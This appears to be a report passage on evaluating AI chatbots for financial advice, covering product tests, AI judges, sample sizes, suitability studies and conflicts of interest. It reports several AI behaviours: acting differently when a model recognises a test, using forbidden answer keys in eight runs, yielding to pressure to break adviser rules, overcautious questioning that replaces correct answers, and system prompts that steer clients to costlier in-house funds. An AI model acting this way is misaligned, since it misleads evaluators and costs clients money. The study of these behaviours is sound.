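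Finally, the firm should repeat and reword its questions. One correct answer may be luck, and a chatbot that gets the barrier right 95 times in 100 still gives one client in 20 a wrong answer. SuperMoney (2026), a financial app company, reports that its assistant answered 988 of 1,000 questions correctly in all seven runs of a test the company wrote itself. This consistency is impressive, but the test used only one set of wordings. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions, then altered the questions for the best performers, whose scores fell. The subject was software testing, not finance, but clients also phrase questions in ways an examiner probably wouldn't. For example, a client might ask about the barrier by saying, "Is my money safe unless the market really tanks?"

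### Correct figures that answer another question

A chatbot could do well on all of this and still mislead a client by giving her a true figure for something she did not ask about. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) use the term "frame collapse" for when a model settles on one reading of an incomplete question without establishing or stating which one. They studied it with questions about Indian mutual funds, where they could calculate the correct answer for every reading.

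Each Indian fund comes in a Direct plan, which investors buy without a distributor, and a Regular plan, whose fees include the distributor's commission. Over three years, one fund's Direct plan returned 14.72 percent a year and its Regular plan 13.97 percent. Both figures correctly answer "What are the returns?", but a client who holds the Regular plan needs the 13.97 percent figure.

The first of three studies tested how models handle ambiguous data. Three models answered the same questions with different records from a lookup tool. When the tool returned all the possible figures, clearly labelled, the models gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. When it returned a single, vaguely named figure that was not the one the user wanted, they gave 96 wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4.1 had to find the net inflow into equity funds and received a field called "growth", which held the month's change in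 total assets. It reported that figure as the inflow, almost three times the true amount. Of five further models, four did at least as badly, while the fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong on 38 of 126 and mostly flagged the gap or asked a question.

The second study gave eleven current models labelled data for both plans. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol named the open choice in every answer that the researchers could score reliably. But in 130 of the 145 answers that showed both plans, the plan in the table's first column came first. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. The researchers did not test whether clients pay more attention to the first figure.

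In the third study, agents with access to an investor's profile calculated what she would receive or owe after selling a fund. One investor lived outside India, so tax would come out of the payment before it reached her bank. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the decisive fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description only mentioned it, and in all 10 when the tool or a checklist required it. With a checklist, GPT-4.1 also looked up the facts in all 10 runs, but it got every answer wrong. In the capital gains case, it applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024. When given the current rule, it answered that case correctly in all five runs.

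Yadav and colleagues chose those two models because both had failed in earlier trials, so the results show how such errors happen but not how often they happen. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs. The brokerage should still test its chatbot with the firm's actual data, including badly named fields, because tests that use clean term sheets may miss the problem.

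A model can also be too cautious. When the researchers told a smaller model to check that its data matched the question before answering, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but it asked the user a question in 33 cases and gave no plainly correct answers. A firm that counted only errors would see a large improvement and miss the lack of correct answers.

### Testing the system around the model

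In the first of those studies, the same models gave 7 or 96 wrong answers depending on the data they received. This supports the main argument of *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) that financial institutions should not approve a system on the model's benchmark scores alone. It is a position paper based on experience at Prometeia, a company that works on validating such systems, and it reports no experiment of its own.

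They divide the evidence a firm needs into five areas: data, model design, performance, use and governance, and IT architecture. Performance covers most of the test described above. The other areas cover whether the documents are current, whether the design suits the task, who handles doubtful cases, and whether the service keeps working under heavy demand. The combined evidence should support a decision to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it.

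Their distinction between three levels of testing is especially useful for product knowledge. A black-box test covers only the client's question and the final answer. A grey-box test adds partial information, such as the passages the system retrieved, and a white-box test covers every step and tool call.

Suppose a client asks what her note pays if the index ends at 61, and the chatbot correctly answers 100. A black-box test would count this as a success, but the retrieved passages might show that the chatbot had opened the term sheet for a different note that happened to have the same barrier. If the next client's note had a barrier of 65, the same mistake would produce a wrong answer.

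The firm can look for the cause of a wrong answer by running the question again with the correct term sheet supplied. If the answer is now right, the document search was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, a better search will not help. Payzun and colleagues do not measure how many additional errors this approach catches, but the case for checking the documents behind an answer is strong without that figure.

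### Who marks the answers?

Ordinary software can mark much of the product test, because an answer such as the note's payout of 61 is either right or wrong. Refusals and explanations are harder to mark. Human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers and firms often use another language model, known as an AI judge.

AI judges have biases that can distort scores. Patel and colleagues used an AI judge to grade the written CFA answers and warned that such judges tend to favour longer responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on those answers rose from 86.6 to 92 percent when it was prompted to explain its reasoning, and some of that gain may have come from longer answers. Such distortions do not always change which models pass. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tried two grading methods on mock Level III exams, and many leading models passed under both.

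A second judge is a useful but limited check. Sugiura and colleagues had a different model re-mark the Japanese exams and got closely matching scores, which is good evidence that the choice of judge mattered little for exam questions with an answer key. Without a key, two judges may agree because they share a blind spot, which Payzun and colleagues call the "agreement illusion". They recommend detailed marking criteria, fixed versions of the judge, several different judges, and regular comparison with human experts.

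Yadav and colleagues tested what information a judge needs to evaluate answers. Of the study's 162 answers based on ambiguous data, 44 attached the user's label to the wrong kind of figure. GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as the judge, identified 17 of the 44 when it was given the data and told what the user had meant. When it also received a dictionary explaining what each data field measured, it identified 40, but it rejected 23 of the 61 acceptable answers.

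In practice, a judge monitoring live conversations is not told what the client meant. Without that information, the same judge still caught 40 of the mislabelled figures with the dictionary's help, but it approved 42 of 52 answers that had chosen one reading of a vague question without flagging the choice. If a brokerage gave its judge the note's term sheet and payment formula, the judge would probably catch most wrong payments. It might still approve an answer that assumed the client could wait until maturity when she had never said so.

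People who know the product should therefore mark a sample of the same answers. The firm should separately count the bad answers the judge passed and the good answers it rejected, because passing a bad answer can cost clients money, while rejecting a good one mostly takes up staff time.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the chatbot makes no mistakes in 300 cases. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The brokerage can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1 percent, but it cannot rule out a rate just below that. When a test finds no mistakes, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

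An error rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 wrong answers in a million conversations. The real number could be much smaller, even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. The firm would need about 30,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to 100 wrong answers in a million conversations. One mistake in the original 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The cases must also be independent and resemble what clients ask. If the firm writes 30 scenarios and rewords each ten times, it has 300 questions, but a chatbot that misunderstands one scenario may fail all ten versions. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and the limit rises to almost 10 percent.

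Random sampling has a different weakness. It can miss the rare conversations in which a wrong answer could cost a client most. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a client whose note is close to its barrier, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no such conversation. The firm therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a separate set of dangerous cases. Payzun and colleagues similarly want firms to report the worst failures and the results for each category, because averages can hide rare but severe errors.

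Large tests are affordable when software can mark them. Claude Fable 5 cost Sugiura and colleagues about $0.56 per exam question at its highest setting, without tools or marking. At that price, 300 questions would cost about $170 and 30,000 about $17,000. But if a compliance officer had to judge refusals at five minutes each, marking 30,000 would take 2,500 hours. It is therefore realistic to demand very low error rates for calculations, but much less so for judgments about buyers.

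### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

FINRA permanently barred a representative who used internet-connected glasses to cheat on the Series 6 licensing exam (Cohen, 2026, *FINRA bars NYLIFE rep who used smart glasses to cheat*). A model can gain a similar advantage, without anyone intending it, if the exam's questions and answers were in its training data.

Patel and colleagues used recent, paywalled mock exams, but could not rule out that paraphrased versions had appeared elsewhere. Sugiura and colleagues used exams held after every training cutoff that developers had reported. This better protects against models having seen the questions in training, though many developers report no cutoff, and some may add newer data later. Models with web access can also look up the answers. The researchers told models not to look up the answer keys, then checked 11,556 attempts and found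 eight that had used them anyway.

A product test can largely avoid the problem because the firm can generate new questions. It can set the barrier at 63 and the ending level at 62, choose different numbers next time, and use a formula to calculate the correct payment. The scenarios about unsuitable buyers are harder to replace, so the firm should keep some of them secret from whoever builds or adjusts the chatbot.

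Fresh questions do not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Recent models often show signs of suspecting that they are being evaluated, and exam prompts make a test easy to recognise. Patel and colleagues, for example, told the model in their prompts that it was taking a test. A chatbot might apply the note's terms carefully in such a test but give a quick, reassuring answer to a client who mentions the note while complaining about her landlord.

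Regulators deal with the same problem in human advisers by sending mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers. A brokerage can similarly write test questions that look like its clients' real messages, with spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and sums of money that aren't round numbers. It can also have a new chatbot answer clients' real questions without showing them the replies. After launch, experts should check a random sample of real conversations. If errors are clearly more common there than in the test, the test was too easy, too different from real use or too recognisable, and the firm should rely on the error rate from the sample.

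### Why an update calls for a new test

The calculation for 300 clean cases applies only to the system that answered them. If the supplier replaces the model, the brokerage has no clean cases for the new model, even if the new model is better on average. In the CFA study, Gemini 3.0 Pro beat its predecessor on written answers but did worse on Level III multiple-choice questions. Payzun and colleagues would also require targeted retesting after changes to the instructions, the document search, the tools or the safeguards.

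Hudson (2026), of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* why this is hard to sustain. New models arrive quickly, each must pass security and supplier checks before a bank can test it on internal data, and the questions need revising as products and rules change. He proposes combining 452 public benchmarks into scores for different areas of banking, so that a bank can shortlist models before testing them internally. He does not present these scores as a replacement for internal evaluation, and they could not replace it here because no public benchmark contains the brokerage's own note.

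His objections are strongest for a bank comparing dozens of models across all its work. The brokerage only has to test the model it plans to use, on the products that model may recommend, and software can generate and mark most of the calculations. After every update, the brokerage could rerun all of those calculations and every case an earlier version got wrong, and have experts review a smaller set of new conversations. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the brokerage will not know when to retest, so it should either insist on a fixed version or run a short test every day.

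## Do current models fit their advice to the client?

A chatbot can describe every term of an investment accurately and still recommend it to a client it does not suit. Tests of product knowledge are therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot's advice suits a particular client, which depends on the client's whole profile.

Whether advice fits a client is also harder to test than a structured note's payout, because no formula gives the right portfolio. For the same 50-year-old, one good adviser might recommend 50 percent in stocks and another 65 percent. So researchers have mostly varied the facts about clients and measured how much the advice changes.

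### Which facts drive the advice?

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 1,000 synthetic clients. Each prompt told the model that it was an experienced financial adviser, described one client and listed 20 products, including savings accounts, Treasury bonds, stock index funds, a college savings plan and cryptocurrency. The model had to choose products, assign them percentages that added up to 100, and explain how the client's profile led to its choices.

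The clients ranged in age from 25 to 75 and in income from $15,000 to $920,000. They also differed in savings, debts, dependents, investment horizon and risk tolerance, which had four levels from conservative to aggressive. Ross and Lo used a sampling method that kept these facts almost unrelated to one another. Among real clients, older people tend to have more savings, so it can be hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or savings.

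Next, they fitted simpler statistical models to the answers. For each type of investment, a simple model predicted the recommended percentage from the client's facts, and Ross and Lo measured how much each fact contributed to the prediction. They scaled the contributions so that they added up to 1, giving each fact *j* a share *s*ⱼ. Feature concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

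If risk tolerance has a share of 0.88 and two other facts have 0.06 each, the feature concentration is 0.7744 + 0.0036 + 0.0036, or about 0.78. If five facts have 0.20 each, it is 0.20. The maximum is 1, reached when one fact has the entire share.

These shares are informative only if the simple model predicts the answers well. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, it explained 88 percent of the variation, and the feature concentration was 0.78. Ross and Lo call this combination of good fit and high concentration heuristic collapse, because the language model bases its decision on one or two facts when it should weigh many. In effect, GPT-4o chose between stocks and bonds according to whether clients called themselves aggressive or conservative.

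Ross and Lo estimated that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight across most models, though two of the shares for stocks were slightly lower. They also ran every model again with an instruction to search the web for interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before answering.

| Model | Risk tolerance's share of the weight for stocks | With web search | Overlap between clients' portfolios | With web search |
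|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The overlap figures compare the portfolios of every pair of clients. A pair's overlap is the sum, across all products, of the smaller of the two clients' percentages, divided by the sum of the larger. If one client has 60 percent in a stock fund and 40 percent in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1.

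GPT-4o relied most heavily on a single fact about the client, yet its portfolios varied most from client to client. A firm therefore cannot infer from varied portfolios that a model has considered each client's whole situation. GPT-5.4 weighed the facts more evenly, and the client's liquid assets, not her risk tolerance, most influenced how much cash it recommended.

Web search improved diversification for all four models, though only slightly for GPT-5.4. It also made the portfolios of all three GPT-5.4 models more alike, perhaps because the searches led them to the same popular products. Its effect on heuristic collapse was mixed. Ross and Lo report that search raised GPT-4o's feature concentration for stocks by 16 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in risk tolerance's share to 81 percent, since that share would limit the concentration to about 0.69.

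Two AI judges compared written explanations for 100 clients. For GPT-5.4, they tended to prefer the explanations written after a search, including on how well the reasoning fitted the client, even though its portfolios had become more similar. A compliance officer who read only the explanations would probably have thought that search had improved the tailoring.

### How much should risk tolerance count?

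In the simplest economic model of portfolio choice, risk tolerance should decide everything. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1969 that, under certain assumptions, an investor's best allocation is

stock share = expected return above cash ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If stocks are expected to beat cash by 4.5 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 15 percent, the variance is 0.0225 and the recommended stock share is 2 divided by the client's risk aversion. A client with a risk aversion of 4 should hold half her money in stocks, and one with 8 should hold a quarter. Age and income do not appear in the formula, so an adviser who followed it exactly would have a feature concentration of 1.

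Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and also found that advice followed stated risk tolerance. According to Ross and Lo, they regard this as broadly appropriate, given portfolio theory. Their view is a serious objection to calling concentration a defect.

But Merton's formula leaves out wages, debts and when a client needs her money. If the 61-year-old woman who must pay for a roof next year described herself as an aggressive investor, the formula would still put much of the money for the roof in stocks. Ross and Lo distinguish a client's willingness to take risk, which she can state, from her capacity for it, which depends on her resources, time horizon and liquidity needs. Suitability rules require an adviser to consider both.

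However, the rules do not require equal weights, and sometimes one fact should dominate, so no value of feature concentration separates suitable from unsuitable advice. For example, GPT-4o's feature concentration was also high for tax-advantaged accounts, at 0.70. The main influence there was whether the client had an education goal, which is a sensible basis for recommending a college savings plan.

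The shares also depend on who is in the sample. If all 1,000 clients had called themselves moderate, risk tolerance would have had a share of zero, even with the same model. A fact that is decisive for a few clients can also have a tiny share overall. For example, if few clients had an imminent bill, that fact would have a small share even if the model correctly kept all of them out of stocks. The shortest horizon in the profiles was one to five years, so the study provides little evidence about advice on money that a client needs within months.

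The facts varied independently, so the profiles could include unlikely people, such as a 75-year-old with a horizon of more than 30 years. Varying the facts this way helps separate the effect of age from that of horizon, but a model may treat odd combinations differently from ordinary ones. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the test with profiles from real financial data.

Their main inference holds for GPT-4o despite these objections. One answer to one question is unlikely to deserve 88 percent of the weight, whatever the right way to allocate a client's savings. GPT-5.4 puts nearly half the weight on other facts, and the data do not show whether that balance is wrong. A brokerage could test for suitability more directly by giving its chatbot pairs of clients who differ in one decisive fact, such as whether the roof needs replacing next year or in 15 years. If both clients get the same advice,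 the firm has found a suitability problem without having to decide on the ideal portfolio.

Ross and Lo tested four models, all from OpenAI, which has since replaced them. A study from October 2026 covers newer models from five companies.

### The same client on a different day

People often state their risk tolerance inconsistently, which makes relying on it a bigger problem. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers ranging from substantial risk to none. Of the 3,712 households where the same person replied both times, 41 percent gave a different answer in 2009.

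Bakshi and colleagues described 800 of these households to seven models and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. They then asked again, replacing the household's 2007 answer about risk with its 2009 answer and keeping the age, education, income and wealth from 2007. Any consistent change in the advice therefore came from the change in that one answer.

The average change in the recommended stock share ranged from 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 16.3 for Mistral Large 4. For the households whose answer had changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating the question with the same answer moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference. One household in the study had $37,000 in financial assets, so a 30-point change would move $11,100 into or out of stocks.

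The financial crisis happened between the two surveys, so some people surely changed their minds for good reasons. But the models' advice moved by similar amounts, 11 to 18 points, when Bakshi and colleagues used answers that 171 people in Basel and Berlin gave six months apart with no crisis in between.

These newer models did use other facts. In a further test with a scale from 0 to 10, among clients who answered 10, they recommended an average of 85 percent in stocks for those under 40 and 55 percent for those aged 60 or over. When clients answered 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth. So the newer models adjusted for capacity for risk when clients were bold, but these two did not when clients were most cautious. This may be appropriate, since an adviser can reasonably refuse to give a client more risk than she wants.

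How far should the advice move when the answer changes? Bakshi and colleagues borrowed a method from psychological testing, which treats an answer as a person's real attitude plus random error. Let ρ be the correlation between the first and second answers, and R² the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts already predict. The fraction of a change in the answer that an adviser should believe is

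λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is 0.26/0.79, or about a third. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. This estimate is much less certain than the swings themselves, because it treats every change of mind as error and assumes that a model's behaviour when told the answer is very reliable shows how it would respond to the client's real attitude. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the standard.

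Younger clients had the least stable advice. The recommended stock share moved by an average of 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 or over. The younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models also reacted more strongly when they did.

### Asking before advising

A human adviser who noticed that a client's answer had changed could ask her about it. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 of the households. In one version, the client's new answer was one level away from her old one, and she then said she had picked the wrong statement. In another, she said the change was deliberate. A good adviser should ignore the mistake and act on the deliberate change.

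| What the model had before advising | Movement after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new answer | 33.5 points | 1.00 |
| A warning that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 0.52 |
| One clarifying question and the client's reply | 1.9 points | 1.12 |

The warning made the advice steadier but the models less responsive to clients who meant what they said. In a related test, the same kind of warning raised the average stock share from 4 to 22 percent for people unwilling to take any financial risk, which is worse advice for those whose caution is real. The question worked much better because it gave the model new information about the client instead of a reason to doubt her.

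This was close to a best case, because the researchers wrote both the question and the clear replies. In practice, a client may answer vaguely, or the model may not ask at all. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry that it won't ask. It used simulated users to press three models to break the rules of assigned roles, including a financial adviser with fiduciary standards. Across the roles, failures were concentrated where the rules required a model to hold back something the user wanted, such as a quick recommendation. An adviser who needs to know about the roof has to resist the same pressure when a client only wants the name of a fund. The models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open-weight models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

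### Advice on the questions people write

Researchers usually write neat client profiles, but real users may leave out half of what an adviser needs. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to an AI model and request advice on spending and investing. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34 percent included a dollar amount.

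The researchers then estimated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. They simulated 1,000 people from age 22, with jobs, pay rises, unemployment and changing markets. Each year, every simulated person sent GPT-5.2 a prompt written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status. The researchers replaced any personal figures in the prompt with the simulated person's own. A second model turned the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest, and the results determined the person's finances the following year.

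The advice was mostly good. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, but almost everyone who followed the advice would own some, mainly through diversified funds. The recommended stock share averaged about 65 percent and declined after age 45, as standard theory suggests. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than that.

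This can be reconciled with Ross and Lo's results. An adviser who told everyone to build an emergency fund and put the rest in a cheap index fund would improve many people's finances with almost no tailoring. But Choukhmane and colleagues did find real differences in the advice given to different clients. For example, prompts that mentioned financial hardship lowered the recommended saving rate by around 10 percentage points, as they should.

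The advice fitted people worse when their circumstances changed. After a job loss, simulated income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even for people with ample savings. GPT-5.2 had usually recommended building an emergency fund, which is meant to make such sharp cuts unnecessary. It also relied on rules of thumb. Almost a third of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and more than 98 percent of its recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of assets, regardless of how long the person was likely to need the money.

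Short prompts explain part of this. When the researchers wrote a structured prompt with full financial details and instructions to plan over a lifetime, the advice smoothed spending better and relied less on round numbers. It still seldom included rebalancing a portfolio that had drifted as markets moved. A firm that collects a full profile before its chatbot answers can therefore expect somewhat better advice from the same model, though some weaknesses would likely remain.

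GPT-5.2 also changed its advice according to the client's gender, which should have made little difference. The researchers took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a statement such as "I am a man." For the same prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended a higher share of diversified stock funds with a male label than with a female one. This accounted for about a third of the gap between men and women, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. The advice given in response to men's prompts led to about 5 percent more wealth at age 60 than the advice given in response to women's. Labels for race had essentially no effect. A suitability test should therefore check for facts that influence the advice too much, as well as those that influence it too little.

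The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. But Choukhmane and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people do what the model recommends, and did not test that assumption.

### Can clients tell when advice is poor?

If clients could recognise advice that did not fit them, they could correct it themselves. Two sets of experiments suggest that many cannot.

*Money talks* (Ahmed, Almond and colleagues, 2025) describes two pilots the FCA ran with language models. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained 241 financial terms in simple language. FCA staff generally rated the explanations highly, and GPT-4's best versions lowered the reading age from 14–16 to 9–10. Some explanations were too childish to be accurate, such as one implying that money from a debit card is magic.

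The other pilot tested whether guidance from a chatbot helped people choose a product. The researchers asked 9,305 UK adults to imagine that they could save £200 a month, would not need the money for a year, and wanted the best interest rate without investing. Participants received guidance from written questions and answers, a chatbot, or both, and then chose from four types of cash savings account. The right answer was a regular saver account.

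Forty-nine percent chose correctly with the written guidance alone. Adding the chatbot made no significant difference, while replacing the written guidance with the chatbot lowered the share by 12 percentage points. About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened it and so saw no guidance. That does not explain the whole drop, because even those who asked the chatbot at least one further question were right only 40 percent of the time.

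Participants who had only the chatbot answered questions about the accounts nearly as well as those given written guidance, averaging 83 percent against 85 percent, but they were worse at picking the account that fitted. Even so, people who had seen the chatbot were more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions in future.

The chatbot was more limited than a current assistant. Participants could not type their own questions and could only choose from three follow-ups, whose answers a language model had generated in advance. Ahmed and colleagues accept that a more interactive version might have done better. The pilot is therefore a poor test of how well ChatGPT would guide a saver today, but it is still good evidence that people can like a source of guidance without making better choices because of it.

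*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) studied live conversations between language models and 64 participants. The models often matched human advisers at finding out what a client wanted. But when they got those preferences wrong, they could steer the client towards unsuitable investments, and participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. Participants were more satisfied with a model that had an extroverted persona, and placed more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice.

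The sample was small and the models are now old, but the result is at least as much about users as about the models. Better models should give bad advice less often, but users would be no better at spotting it. A firm that judged its chatbot by customer ratings might even choose a more charming version that gives less suitable advice.

### How much do human advisers tailor their advice?

Human advisers are an easier standard for AI models to meet than the suitability rules might suggest. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and their 800,000 clients. The data included each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

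These and other client characteristics explained only 13 percent of the variation in how much of their portfolios clients held in stocks. Accounting for which adviser each client had raised the figure to 32 percent. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of risk-taking to one at the 75th increased the stock share by 20 percentage points. For a client with $100,000, that is $20,000 more in stocks.

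Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had switched advisers to test whether cautious clients were just choosing cautious advisers. After accounting for lasting differences between clients, adding the adviser still raised the explained variation in clients' stock shares from 30 to 45 percent. The best predictor of a client's stock share was the adviser's own portfolio, where the researchers could observe it. Many advisers seem to have recommended what they would have wanted for themselves.

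Human advisers did respond to risk tolerance. The least tolerant clients held about 40 percent in stocks on average and the most tolerant about 80 percent. Age mattered less. The stock share peaked at 75 percent before age 40 and fell by only 5 to 10 points as retirement approached. The journal version by Foerster and colleagues (2017) again finds limited customisation in a smaller sample, which the investment firm Alpha Architect (2017) puts at 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients. The data end in 2012, before Canada adopted its current know-your-product rules, so advisers there may tailor their advice more today.

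Comparing the 13 percent for human advisers with the 88 percent for GPT-4o's stock allocations is an unfair test of how much the humans tailor their advice. GPT-4o saw only the facts in the profile, so little else could have caused its answers to vary. A real adviser may know that a client's brother is ill or that she sold everything in the last crash, and none of this appears in the researchers' data. Real portfolios also reflect old purchases and clients who ignored advice.

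Experiments that give advisers written descriptions of clients avoid most of these difficulties. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024), Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professionals and ordinary people how much hypothetical investors should hold in risky assets. The professionals' answers tended to depend more on the investor's characteristics than ordinary people's did, but also more on the professionals' own risk aversion and income. In a 2026 study by the same team, which Bakshi and colleagues summarise, a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did.

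Human advice tends to depend too much on who gives it, while the models' advice can depend too much on how a client answers one question. Replacing a typical adviser in Foerster's data with a model might bring portfolios closer to what clients say they want. But a client who overstates her appetite for risk could be worse off, because the human adviser's habits might have led to a less risky portfolio.

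A model's average recommendation can hide a poor fit with individual clients. A model could average a prudent-looking 50 percent in stocks by recommending 80 percent to someone who needs the money next year and 20 percent to a 30-year-old saving for retirement. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared professional advisers with several language models on the same hypothetical clients. King's College London's summary of the study, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, warns against mistaking caution for suitability and recommends testing each model separately and client by client.

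## What changes when the AI is built or paid to sell?

In the tests of client fit, nobody earned more when a model recommended one product over another. Banks, brokerages and app companies often earn more from some recommendations than others, and they can build an AI adviser with that income in mind.

Suppose a bank's brokerage offers two funds that track the same stock index. Another company runs one of them and charges 0.1 percent a year, while the bank runs the other and charges 0.8 percent. A client who invests $50,000 pays about $50 a year in the other company's fund and $400 in the bank's. She gets nothing for the extra $350, but it gives the bank a good reason to want its chatbot to sell the bank's fund.

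### How marketing turns into a recommendation

Marketing presents a product to an audience, whereas a recommendation suggests an action to a particular client. A company that advertises a fund must describe it fairly but, unlike a broker who recommends it, does not have to check that it suits the reader.

The bank's client might ask its chatbot why her savings account pays so little. The chatbot explains how banks set interest rates, which is education. It adds that the bank's index fund has grown faster than cash over the past ten years, which is marketing. She mentions that she is 45 and will not need the money until she retires. The chatbot replies that people in her position often choose the fund, and offers to open an account. She could now reasonably take its messages as a suggestion to buy, so the best-interest duty probably applies, even though she never asked for advice and the screen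 showed no notice of the change.

A chatbot can tailor its next message to whatever the client types, so the better it is at marketing, the sooner it is likely to start recommending. A firm that wanted its chatbot only to advertise would have to stop it from using what clients say about themselves, and would lose much of the benefit of having one.

### What the advertising rules require

FINRA's *Communications with the Public* (Rule 2210) requires American brokerages' written messages to investors to be fair and balanced and to give a sound basis for evaluating the facts about a security. If the bank's chatbot quotes the fund's ten-year return, it should also make clear that the fund can lose money.

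How closely a firm must check a message depends partly on how many people receive it. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days is correspondence, which the firm can usually review after sending it. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication, which a qualified supervisor must generally approve before the firm uses it.

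FINRA added two answers on AI to its guidance on the rule in May 2024. In answer B.4, it said that a chatbot's messages to investors may fall into any of the rule's categories and that firms must supervise them accordingly, as freewritings.law's *Frequently Asked Questions for FINRA Member Firms on AI Use* (2024) explains. In answer D.8, it confirmed that firms are as responsible for AI-written material as for anything their staff write. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that one investor's exchange with a chatbot is likely to be correspondence, while a standard reply that reaches more than 25 investors in a month is likely to be a retail communication.

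That distinction works poorly for a language model, which seldom uses the same words twice. If the bank tells its chatbot to promote the fund, 10,000 clients might each read a differently worded pitch. Each pitch could count as correspondence and go out without the supervisor's approval that the same pitch would need in a leaflet. It would make more sense for the supervisor to approve the instruction and the claims the chatbot may make.

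Even a carefully approved message can cost the client $350 a year. The chatbot could accurately say that the bank's fund tracks the index, costs 0.8 percent and may fall in value. Rule 2210 would not normally require it to add that a cheaper fund tracks the same index.

In the UK, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts financial promotions, meaning invitations or inducements to invest. A company that communicates one in the course of business commits a criminal offence unless the FCA has authorised the company, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. Authorised firms' promotions must be clear, fair and not misleading.

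These rules could apply to companies that the FCA leaves outside its rules on advice. A developer can argue that investment advice is not its business, but section 21 covers promotions made in the course of any business. An assistant that neutrally explains a fund probably induces nobody to buy it. If the fund's manager pays the developer for favourable mentions, the same assistant looks much more like a promoter. The developer could not easily use the exemption for companies that only transmit other people's words, because its model composes the message. An authorised firm is also not allowed to approve a promotion for use in an "interactive dialogue" such as a phone call. Lawyers could argue over whether a chat counts as one, since it leaves a written record, as an email does.

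### How a seller's interest gets into the advice

The most direct way for the bank to make its AI favour its own fund is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that a firm gives a model before the conversation starts. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines, in which the company approved of an assistant that obeyed a shop's instruction to steer customers towards the shop's own products. This is reasonable in a shop, where customers expect it, but a brokerage client is entitled to a recommendation in her best interest.

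The bank could instead leave the cheaper fund off the list the chatbot chooses from. The chatbot might then always pick the best product on that list and still cost the client $350 a year. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many robo-advisers, particularly those connected to large financial institutions, earn money from affiliated funds. Many also earn money from clients' spare cash, as Schwab did.

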